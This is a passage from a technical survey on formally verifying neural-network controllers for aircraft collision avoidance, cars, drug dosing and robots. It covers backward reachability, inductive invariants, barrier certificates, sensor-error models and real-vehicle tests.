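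To prove that a system avoids an unsafe set, a tool can use an over-approximation of the may set, such as 1.5 to 4.5 in the example. To prove that the system reaches its goal, the tool needs an *under-approximation* of the must set, which is a set that lies entirely inside the true one. In the example, 2.5 to 3.5 would be a valid under-approximation.

For the over-approximation, the program finds the smallest and largest values each state variable can take among states that could reach the target in one step. These values form a box, and finding them involves solving the same kind of optimisation problem as the forward tool OvertPoly. The first box is usually far too large because the bounds on the network and the motion have to hold over the whole region in which the system is supposed to operate. The program then calculates new bounds that only have to hold inside the box, which gives a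 smaller box, and repeats this until the box stops shrinking much. The guarantee applies only to trajectories that stay inside the original operating region.

For the under-approximation, the program searches inside the over-approximation for a large box from which every trajectory reaches the goal. One version tests many sample states and fits a box among those that reach the goal. A forward analysis then has to confirm that every state in the box leads to the goal, because testing samples doesn't prove anything about the states between them.

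Akinwande and colleagues tested these methods on a cart attached to a spring, a car with four state variables and a rotating aircraft with six. They trained networks of three sizes for each system. The table compares their over-approximations with those of HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool, for the medium networks after five steps backward. Volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | HyBReach-MILP: time (s) | Volume | New method: time (s) | Volume |
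|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 1.1 | 0.139 | 5.2 | 0.041 |
| Car | 4,981 | 1,700 | 125 | 42 |
| Aircraft | 1,903 | 373,000 | 1,060 | 125 |

The new boxes are about 40 times smaller for the car and nearly 3,000 times smaller for the aircraft. Part of this difference arises because HyBReach-MILP often exceeded the limit of 900 seconds per calculation, which left it with loose bounds. The new method was also unusually quick on the medium car network. It took 1,898 seconds on the small network and 1,611 on the large one.

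The under-approximations improved less evenly. On the cart, an older tool called BURNS found larger sets than the new methods, although no forward analysis had confirmed BURNS's sets. All the new methods found usable sets on the car and the aircraft, where BURNS found none.

### FABRIC

The FABRIC strategy combines a forward analysis, which follows the system from its initial set for most of the horizon, with a backward analysis, which covers the last few steps. The avoid property holds if no forward set overlaps the unsafe set and the last one contains no state that could enter the unsafe set in the remaining steps. The reach property holds if the last forward set lies inside the under-approximation of the states that must reach the goal.

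The table gives the times in seconds for the medium networks. A single forward analysis can check both properties, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| System | Steps forward and backward | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 15 and 5 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Car | 47 and 3 | 1,158 | 260 | 261 | 521 |
| Aircraft | 8 and 2 | 5,823 | 3,459 | 7,350 | 10,808 |

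On the car, replacing the last three of 50 forward steps with backward analysis cut the time for each property by more than a factor of four, and by more than a factor of seven for the large network. This is probably because the forward sets are largest near the end, which makes those steps the slowest. On the cart, the backward analysis took more time than it saved. On the aircraft, it helped only with the avoid property, so FABRIC took almost twice as long as the forward analysis to prove both properties.

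These gains are relative to one forward method, OvertPoly. *Closing the Loop*, which Akinwande and colleagues published six months later, presents CLIPPER, a forward program much faster than OvertPoly. The published times for FABRIC and CLIPPER cannot be compared directly because the FABRIC tests used newly trained controllers.

FABRIC searches only two to five steps back, whereas Bak and Tran followed one collision back through 158 states. They could search that far because the aircraft's motion under each advisory is linear and easy to reverse, and because rounding gave them the network's exact advice in every cell. Without those simplifications, each step backward adds error. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), an earlier account of FABRIC's approach, states that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly.

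Backward sets can also guide the design of a controller. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, calculate sets of states from which some permitted command leads safely towards the goal, then train a network to steer through them. A safe command exists for every state in these sets, but the network may not output one, so the guarantee for the trained network is only statistical.

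## Proofs that hold without a time limit

Forward and backward analyses follow the system step by step, so their computing time grows with the horizon, and usually their error does too. An inductive proof instead uses a region of states that the system can never leave, known as an *invariant*. For a region $I$, the proof has three parts:

1. Every state in the initial set lies in $I$.
2. No state in $I$ is unsafe.
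3. From every state in $I$, under every permitted disturbance, the next state is also in $I$.

The system starts in $I$ and each step keeps it there, so it stays in $I$ for as long as it runs. The proof doesn't require computing where the system will be after 500 steps. If the plant moves continuously between control steps, the third part must also show that it doesn't enter the unsafe set, even briefly, between them.

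### A condition on a single step

The third part involves only one run of the network, yet it gives safety for all time. In the earlier scalar example, the next state is $1.1x + u$, and $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. The reference controller makes the next state $0.8x$, and the region $I$ is the whole safe range. If the network's output can be 0.25 too high, the state after $x = 1$ can be $0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05$, which is outside the region, so the proof fails. If the error is at most 0.2, the next state is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

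The condition can also be written directly for the network's output $f(x)$, without the reference controller:

$$-1 \le 1.1x + f(x) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ between } -1 \text{ and } 1.$$

The output must lie between −1 and 1 at $x = 0$, and between −2.1 and −0.1 at $x = 1$. In the middle of the range, this condition allows larger errors than a fixed tolerance of 0.2 does. It also takes the direction of the error into account. The controller whose errors of 0.25 always pushed $x$ back towards zero passes, because it moves $x$ from 1 to 0.55, but the controller whose output was always 0.25 too high fails.

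A verifier for single runs of a network can check this condition. The earlier check missed the failure because it measured the distance from the reference controller instead of testing whether the next state stays in the region.

### Barrier certificates

In two or more dimensions, a convenient way to describe a region is with a function $B$ that is negative or zero inside it and positive outside. Such a function is a *barrier certificate* if

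$$\begin{aligned} B(x) &\le 0 && \text{for every } x \text{ in the initial set,}\\ B(x) &> 0 && \text{for every } x \text{ in the unsafe set,}\\ B(g(x)) &\le 0 && \text{for every } x \text{ with } B(x) \le 0, \end{aligned}$$

where $g(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ under the network's control. For a system that moves continuously, the third condition becomes a condition on the boundary. Wherever $B$ is zero, it must be decreasing along the motion, so that the system turns back before it can cross.

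Network verifiers usually accept only boxes of inputs, while these regions tend to be curved. Li and colleagues get around this in their treatment of Lyapunov functions, which resemble an energy that falls at every step. If $V$ is such a function and the region contains the states in a box $\mathcal{B}$ with $V(x) < \rho$, the verifier has to show that every $x$ in the box satisfies

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and }\ g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\big).$$

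States outside the region satisfy the first alternative automatically. The second requires states inside it to stay there and $V$ to fall by at least a fraction $\kappa$. This condition is stricter than safety requires, but meeting it also proves that the system settles.

Li and colleagues also allow for a disturbance that can raise $V$ by up to $\nu$ per step. The region is still invariant if $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$. In the scalar example, take $V(x) = |x|$ and treat the network's error as the disturbance. The reference controller reduces $V$ by 20% at each step ($\kappa = 0.2$) and the region ends at $V = 1$ ($\rho = 1$), so the largest permitted error is again 0.2.

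For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to be the barrier certificate. They penalise it at sampled states where it violates one of the three conditions, then use a verifier to search for remaining violations. If the verifier finds a state that violates a condition, they add it to the training data and train again. The network counts as a certificate only after the verifier has checked the whole region and found no violations.

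That check is the difficult part. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods rely on general-purpose logic solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. ReLU networks also cause a problem for continuous motion. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) explains that the usual derivative-based test doesn't apply to them, because their slope jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a way to avoid the separate check by training on whole sets of states instead of samples, so that the certificate is valid if the training converges. Its tests used tiny networks, with at most ten neurons per hidden layer, and the shallowest could not represent certificates for the more complex systems.

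### Proven advisories for ACAS X

Engineers can also derive the region by hand from the equations of motion. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for the climb and descend advisories of ACAS X, before anyone applied the method to neural networks that imitate it. They worked out the positions and speeds from which each advisory is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover.

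Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same altitude and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 ft/s. The pilot must accelerate upwards at $g/4$ or more. At exactly $g/4$, the ownship reaches 25 ft/s after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and is 100 feet above the intruder after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft take at least 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally, provided the pilot reacts at once and the intruder stays level. A pilot who climbs harder gains more separation. The proof covers all such responses, and it keeps quantities like the acceleration as symbols, so it can be reused when the system's parameters change.

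*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a compact form of the theorem, where $L$ means that the current advisory is safe in the current state:

$$(\text{init} \wedge L) \;\rightarrow\; [\,((\text{advisory};\,?L \;\cup\; \text{skip});\ \text{acc};\ \text{motion})^*\,]\ \text{no collision}.$$

This is a formula of *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that include both decisions and equations of motion. Inside the square brackets, the system either picks a new advisory that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star means that these steps can repeat any number of times, and the brackets mean that the conclusion must hold after every possible run.

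Checking the real system's table directly would have been impractical. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases at half a trillion or more. With a proven region, engineers only have to compare the table's advice with the advisories the region permits. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, an earlier version of their paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues report cases where the ACAS X version they examined gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem.

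Those proofs assume that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre within limits, and prove that the ownship always has a response that avoids a collision. A controller that follows the advice still has to find one of those responses.

### VerSAILLE

Teuber and colleagues reuse proofs of this kind for neural networks, with a method they call VerSAILLE. The proof shows that a controller is safe forever if it obeys a *control envelope*, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them. VerSAILLE turns the envelope into a property of the network:

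$$\text{state in the invariant} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the network's action is permitted}.$$

If a sound verifier proves this property, the network can replace the envelope in the loop and the safety proof still holds. The verifier doesn't need to analyse the motion, because the envelope's proof already covers it.

In their car example, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 100 (the model has no units). Let $p$ be the gap to the car in front and $c$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The invariant contains the states from which full braking prevents a crash:

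$$p > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p \ge \frac{c^2}{200}.$$

At a closing speed of 20, the car needs a gap of at least 2 to stop. Holding that speed for 0.1 seconds uses up another 2, so the envelope permits it only when the gap is more than 4. Maximum acceleration requires a gap of more than 7. At a gap of 3, the envelope forbids holding speed because, although the car would not crash within the next 0.1 seconds, it would then have a gap of only 1 and need 2 to stop.

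*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same logic for highway driving. In its model, the surrounding cars can change speed, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power can vary within bounds.

### Mosaic

Mosaic, a method by Teuber and colleagues, breaks curved conditions, such as the one with $c^2$, into the linear queries that fast verifiers accept. It also simplifies the logic, because these verifiers take a simple list of conditions, while an envelope can combine dozens of them with "and" and "or".

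Mosaic first encloses each curve between straight lines. In the car example, the line $p = 0.1c - 0.5$ touches the curve $p = c^2/200$ at a closing speed of 10 and lies below it everywhere else. The region above the line contains the whole invariant, so a check of that region can't miss a violation. But the region also contains states from which a crash is unavoidable, such as a gap of 1.7 at a closing speed of 20, and a forbidden action found in one of those states would be a false alarm.

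Mosaic then divides the inputs into pieces and gives each piece its own list of forbidden outputs, so the verifier doesn't have to analyse the same inputs repeatedly. Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries for one of the aircraft networks, where listing every combination of conditions separately could have produced 39 trillion cases.

Finally, Mosaic removes the false alarms. Around any counterexample, there is a region where every ReLU stays in one state, so the network is linear there. Mosaic gives this linear function and the original curved conditions to an exact solver, which has to handle only a few input variables instead of hundreds of neurons. If the solver confirms a violation, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, Mosaic discards it. This makes the method complete for the network property as well as sound.

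The exact solvers could not handle the whole network on their own. Teuber and colleagues gave six general-purpose solvers two versions of a car-control network with 256 ReLUs. None settled either case within 12 hours; some ran out of time or memory, and the others returned "unknown". N³V, the program that implements Mosaic, took 87 seconds to find violations in one version and 124 seconds to prove the property for the other.

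### Results for vertical collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to eight VerticalCAS networks with 270 ReLUs each, using the region from Jeannin and colleagues' first theorem. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the ownship. The ownship climbs or descends at up to 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 seconds remain before the aircraft meet horizontally. The table gives the result for each network.

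| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | proven | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | proven | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | violated | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | violated | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | violated | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
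| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | violated | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | violated | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | violated | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The "do not climb" proof needed the exact solver because the straight-line approximation alone produced false counterexamples. The analysis took about 28 hours, mostly to list every region where the other six networks break the rule. These lists are useful for retraining or for deciding where a backup controller should take over. The number of regions doesn't show how much of the input space is affected, because the regions, each a linear piece of the network, differ in size.

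Teuber and colleagues show a near mid-air collision for each of the six networks. In one example, the network reverses an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, advising a descent at least that fast, and the near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Five examples involve a reversal. In the sixth, the network repeats an advisory for a strengthened descent that leads to the near mid-air collision.

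The two proofs don't show that an encounter that begins with "do not climb" or "do not descend" will end safely. If one of the proven networks advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the next advisory comes from a network with 34,658 counterexample regions. A proof for the whole system would have to cover every network the loop can reach. The analysis also leaves out all "clear of conflict" advisories, which made up most of the unsafe advice that Julian and colleagues found in VerticalCAS. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found collisions for both proven networks too.

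### Comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues compared N³V with forward reachability tools on the car example, not on the aircraft networks. About 3% of the car network's inputs led to forbidden actions, some of which caused crashes. The researchers retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs inside the regions where N³V had found counterexamples. N³V then proved the new network safe for trips of any length, except in a small region with gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake would have to take over.

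Four tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP competition had to check only 0.009% of the states that N³V covered. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown". N³V took 124 seconds to produce a proof with no time limit.

This comparison favours N³V because it starts from an invariant that people had already found and proved, while the other tools start with only the equations of motion. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried to use NNV to prove that no trajectory leaves the invariant. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out the states closest to it, where a wrong action is most likely to cause a crash. With some settings, NNV then verified the original network for gaps between 2 and 3, even though it has real counterexamples there.

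In a third example, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew for 30,000 simulated steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only under particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur when the simulator draws each gust at random.

### Vancomycert

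The drug-dosing proof by Sirman and colleagues is split in the same way. The verifier Marabou checks the dose condition for the network, and Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, covers the effect of repeated doses by induction on the number of doses. When the patient is due for another dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the concentration from those doses can only fall. The dose condition ensures that the new dose adds no more than the remaining margin, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

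Sirman and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on simulated patients and completed the proof. It holds for any number of doses. It also covers a range of patients, because the rates at which the body absorbs and clears the drug are parameters.

However, Rocq accepts the verifier's answer as an axiom, so a bug in the verifier or in the translation between the two programs could invalidate the result. The total in the theorem also includes only the drug from the recorded doses, not what remains of the drug that was in the blood at the start. The same induction should work with that amount included, as long as it is already falling. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats infections.

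### Repairing a controller until the proof succeeds

When a proof fails, engineers can retrain the network, but this may introduce new errors elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes only the decisions that block the proof. It works with controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one action in each, much like the rounded ACAS Xu networks.

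ReachECO runs a forward analysis until some set of states could become unsafe, then looks for a different action in that cell that would keep the system safe. If none exists, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and searches for an action from which the system can stay safe for one step longer. Each cell can have only one action, but repairs for different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore looks for a set of changes that meets the requirements of every repair, and the forward analysis restarts from the first step those changes affect.

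The forward analysis can also produce an invariant. If every state reachable in one step from a set lies within that set, the system can never leave it. In the earlier scalar loop with linear bounds, the radius shrank from 1 to 0.55 in the first step, so a tool could have stopped there and reported the system safe for all time.

Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers for a version of the car problem and proved all five safe without a time limit. When they supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, repair took about two seconds per controller and changed about 8% of it. Without that set, repair took 19 seconds and changed about 13%. Retraining the same kind of controller on its counterexamples also led to a proof, but changed 97%. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

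They also repaired three controllers for ARCH-COMP's docking task, changing less than 0.001% of the cells, and proved them safe until the spacecraft docks. The competition's own network is a different controller and has still not been proved safe.

### Finding a suitable region

The main difficulty in an inductive proof is finding the region. It must be large enough to contain every starting state and every state that follows, but small enough to exclude the unsafe set and any state from which no action can prevent an accident. For the car, the braking-distance formula gives the region directly. No method can always find one, because safety without a time limit is undecidable in general.

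A region can also exclude states or actions that are safe. The theorem used for VerticalCAS permits an advisory only if the ownship could follow it indefinitely without a collision. Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and will come within 500 feet horizontally in five seconds. A climb at 1,500 feet per minute may gain only 86 feet by then, so the rule forbids it. But if the system strengthens the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute after one second, the ownship gains at least 118 feet. The first advisory is therefore safe if the stronger one follows. So a counterexample to the rule doesn't always lead to a collision, which is why the six published encounters are stronger evidence than the region counts. Jeannin and colleagues also proved more complicated regions that allow for a later advisory.

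The proof can fail because of the chosen region even when the controller is safe. Take the scalar controller whose output is always 0.25 too high, but with a safe range of −1.3 to 1.3 instead of −1 to 1. For starts between −1 and 1, the region from −1 to 1 still fails, because the state can move from 1 to 1.05. The larger region from −1.25 to 1.25 works, since $0.8 \times 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.25$, and it lies within the safe range, so the system is safe.

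The cause of a failed proof can also remain unknown. One of Kresse and colleagues' controllers drives a car around an obstacle. It had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the forward analysis found a possible violation after three steps. After ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, the proof succeeded. The sampled trajectories almost never visited several of the repaired regions, so Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair had removed a rare collision or a false alarm caused by the over-approximation.

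## Sensor error, model error and tests on real vehicles

Most of the proofs so far assume that the network receives the true state. A real controller receives a measurement, which can be wrong at every control step. Enlarging the initial set doesn't account for this, because it only adds uncertainty about where the system starts.

The earlier scalar loop shows the difference. The next state is $1.1x + u$, the controller outputs −0.3 times its reading, and $x$ must stay between −1 and 1. If the reading is $x + e$, the loop becomes

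$$x' = 0.8x - 0.3e.$$

The table gives the largest possible $x$ in two cases. In the first, the readings are exact and $x$ starts anywhere within 0.8 of zero. In the second, $x$ starts at zero, but the sensor always reads 0.8 too low.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain start, exact readings | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.512 | 0.328 | 0.134 | 0.107 |
| Known start, readings 0.8 too low | 0 | 0.240 | 0.432 | 0.708 | 0.999 | 1.039 |

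The controller corrects an uncertain start within a few steps, but the faulty sensor drives the system out of its safe range at step 9. With exact readings, the loop is safe from every start between −1 and 1, so no initial set inside the safe range would have revealed this failure.

Random noise of the same size would probably not reveal it either. If each error were drawn independently from between −0.8 and 0.8, the errors would mostly cancel out and $x$ would have a standard deviation of only about 0.23.

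### A new error at every step

The usual model lets the network read any state within a fixed distance of the true one. If $f$ is the network and $g$ gives the plant's next state, then

$$x_{k+1} = g\big(x_k,\ f(x_k + e_k)\big), \qquad |e_k| \le \bar e \ \text{ for every } k.$$

Each state variable has its own bound in $\bar e$, such as 100 feet for a position. The property must hold for every sequence of errors within the bounds, including a constant error and one that changes sign at every step.

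In a forward analysis, the tool widens the box of states by the maximum sensor error to bound the network's output, but uses the original box to compute the plant's motion. If the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead and the error is at most 100 feet, the network's input may be anything from 7,900 to 8,600 feet, but the aircraft still move from their true positions.

A small error doesn't change a network's advice if the advice is the same for all nearby states, but near a boundary between two advisories it can change a left turn to a right turn, and this can happen again a second later. Position errors of up to 5% left HorizontalCAS open to repeated reversals in this way.

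An error in the plant model affects the motion directly, regardless of the network's input. Verifiers usually represent this error as a disturbance in the equations of motion, such as a small range of turn rates instead of one exact rate.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes the states from which the worst possible errors lead to a failure. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest distance that permitted errors and disturbances can cause between time $t$ and the horizon, starting from $x$. A state is safe if its value is positive.

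At the horizon, no time is left for anything to change, so $V = l$. The program then works backward in small time steps over a grid of states. To update a grid point, it needs the fastest rate at which an error $e$ and a disturbance $d$ can lower the value there:

$$\min_{d,\,e}\ \nabla V(x,t)\cdot h\big(x,\ f(x+e),\ d\big),$$

where $h$ gives the rate of change of the state and $\nabla V$ is the slope of the value. Hamilton-Jacobi methods normally also search for the best command, on the assumption that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues avoid that assumption by fixing the controller in advance, so only the errors and disturbances remain free.

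For a simple controller, the program can find this minimum exactly. For a network, it uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the output over all possible readings, then treats every command within those bounds as possible. This may mark some safe states as unsafe, but it will not mark unsafe states as safe.

Their first test is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset $\hat p$ (in metres) and heading error $\hat\theta$ (in radians) from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and the aircraft turns at the rate

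$$u = \tan(-0.013\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta).$$

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres from the centreline within 20 seconds. A constant error matters for the same reason as in the scalar loop. If the heading estimate is always one degree off, this formula makes the aircraft settle about 0.6 metres from the centreline.

Lin and colleagues based their error bounds on the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting point with bounds that contained 99.68% of those errors. When the bounds contained 99.7%, the proof failed for this controller but succeeded for others with different constants in the formula. The calculation took at most two seconds for each set of bounds.

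The 99.68% is the share of individual errors that fall within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. About one error in 300 exceeds the bounds, so if the camera took ten independent images per second, roughly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one such error. One bad reading would rarely push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run. A real camera's errors could also be larger than those in the simulator.

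The second test is a rover that drives between obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second. With its headlights off, the possible error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the lights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues compared a controller stored on a grid with a network trained to imitate it. The network had a larger set of possibly unsafe states, partly because it imitated the grid controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its output were loose.

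For the grid controller, 10,000 simulations with random errors from every grid point missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation found. The estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

For each state, the calculation also gives the longest time the rover can safely drive without lights. With a policy based on these times, the rover stayed safe when it started from states that had previously led to collisions. The policy turned the lights on slightly earlier for the network than for the grid controller.

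Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, one of the tools that follow sets step by step. They ran both on a simpler rover problem with one obstacle and the same network. NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was 1.9 times as large as theirs after half a second and 3.2 times after 2.5 seconds, because NNV enclosed the states in a new box at every step. Their Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

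But the grid limits the method to systems with few state variables. The aircraft and the rover have three each. At 100 points per variable, the 12-variable quadrotor from ARCH-COMP would need $10^{24}$ grid points.

### Controllers that act on camera images

The taxiing analysis treats the camera and the network behind it as a source of estimates with bounded errors, without modeling the camera itself. Some controllers take the image directly as input and never produce an estimate to compare with the true state.

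An obvious approach is to let every pixel vary by a small amount. But a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel in the image, and a bound wide enough to allow for that would also allow almost any other image. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, instead model how the image depends on the state. They cut the scene into parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and rotate and shift each part as the state requires. They then blend the parts back into one image. With a single arm, each pixel has the value

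$$\alpha\,Y_{\text{arm}} + (1-\alpha)\,Y_{\text{background}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 where the arm covers the pixel and 0 where it doesn't.

Suppose the arm's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees. At 50 pixels from the pivot, the arm can shift by about 4 pixels, so pixels near its edges may show either the arm or the background. Pixels far from the arm don't change. The program calculates linear bounds on every pixel in terms of the angle, then passes them through the blending formula, the network and the equations of motion. This produces a box that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

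Estornell and colleagues tested this on three standard simulated problems: a cart balancing a pole, a single pendulum and a pendulum with two arms. The largest images had 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, or 30,000 network inputs. Bounding one such image took 4 seconds for the single pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the two-armed pendulum. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps but grew looser over time. They were also looser for larger images, but this may be partly because each image size had its own controller.

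This model assumes that the state determines the image exactly. It covers uncertainty about the arm's angle, but not glare, dirt on the lens or an object that isn't in the scene description. Estornell and colleagues write that real-world use would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

### Rounding error

Computers also introduce small errors because they store numbers with limited precision. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ and $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ differ in the last digit. Two processors that add the terms of a network's weighted sums in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores. This rarely matters, but if two advisories are almost tied, the aircraft may turn left on one processor and right on the other.

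A verifier can allow for the controller's rounding by treating it as another small error at every step, but the proof then needs some margin. In the earlier scalar example with the safe range from −1.3 to 1.3, the invariant from −1.25 to 1.25 has no margin, because the state can land exactly on its edge. A region from −1.26 to 1.26 has a margin of 0.002, far larger than typical rounding errors.

The verifier's arithmetic can also introduce rounding errors. A verifier can guard against them by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its sets can only become too large. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation has a larger numerical error because it approximates a continuous function on a grid. A fully rigorous proof would have to bound that error too.

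### A verified racing car

Experiments with a small autonomous racing car let researchers compare proofs directly with real runs. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, trained neural networks to steer the car through a hallway with a right-angled turn. The car measures the distance to the walls with LiDAR, which sends out laser rays in many directions. The model calculates each ray's reading from the car's position, its heading and the wall the ray hits.

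The car starts anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. The property to prove is that it stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that read 21 rays each, six with DDPG and six with TD3, a later learning algorithm designed to make training more stable. The verifier, Verisig, cut the starting range into small pieces and proved the property for seven of the 12. Based on the average time reported per piece, each proof took 42 to 115 hours of computing.

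Verisig spent only about 10% of this time on the network. It spent most of the time on the car and the LiDAR model, because when the car's position is uncertain, one ray could hit any of several walls, and Verisig has to follow each case separately. It could handle at most about 40 rays, while the car's real scanner has 1,081.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each network in a hallway of the same dimensions, and ten more times after covering most of the reflective surfaces. The car crashed in 44 of the 120 runs without covers and 11 of the 120 runs with them. The table groups the results by the outcome of the proof.

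| Networks | Crashes, surfaces covered | Crashes, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Proved with pieces of 0.5 cm (5, all TD3) | 4 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Proved with pieces of 0.2 cm (2, both DDPG) | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Not proved (4 DDPG, 1 TD3) | 5 of 50 | 21 of 50 |

One of the verified networks crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to the LiDAR. When a ray bounces off a reflective surface, the scanner may receive no usable return and register open space where there is a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which studies the same car, describes these faults as apparent gaps in the surroundings. Some faults remained after the researchers covered the reflective surfaces, and these caused the crashes in the covered hallway.

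The proofs may still be correct for the model, but in the model every ray measures the distance to the wall it hits. A proof covers every start in the initial set, so a single crash from one of those starts shows that the real system differs from the model or that the verifier has a bug.

When the surfaces were covered, the verified networks crashed in 6 of 70 runs and the others in 5 of 50. These rates are almost the same, so a proof did little to predict which networks would do better, although Ivanov and colleagues say that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in these runs. The size of the pieces seems more informative, since the two networks that needed smaller pieces did worst in the uncovered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that such networks are more sensitive to their inputs, but the training algorithm may explain the difference instead, because both were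 trained with DDPG and the other five with TD3.

Making five rays near the turn go missing at random in simulation reproduced the failures. The four networks tested this way were safe in 24, 51, 75 and 83% of simulated runs, and in 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten real runs each. This is a good use of a vehicle test, because an unexpected crash led to a better model. Attempts to train a network that coped with the faults failed.

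These faults would be better modelled by letting a few rays fail and keeping the rest accurate than by bounding the measurement error on every ray. The scanner's range is 5 metres, so a wall 1 metre away may appear to be 5 metres away. If every ray could be wrong by 4 metres, the network's input could be almost anything and no useful proof would be possible. Letting only a few rays fail still leaves many cases to check, because there are 20,349 ways to choose five failed rays out of 21, and the choice can change at each of the 70 control steps.

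### Flight tests

ACAS Xu has been flight-tested several times, but not to check a proof. Marston's *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* documents the first series, flown at Edwards Air Force Base in November and December 2014. According to Aviation Today (2017), later flights collected data to validate simulation models.

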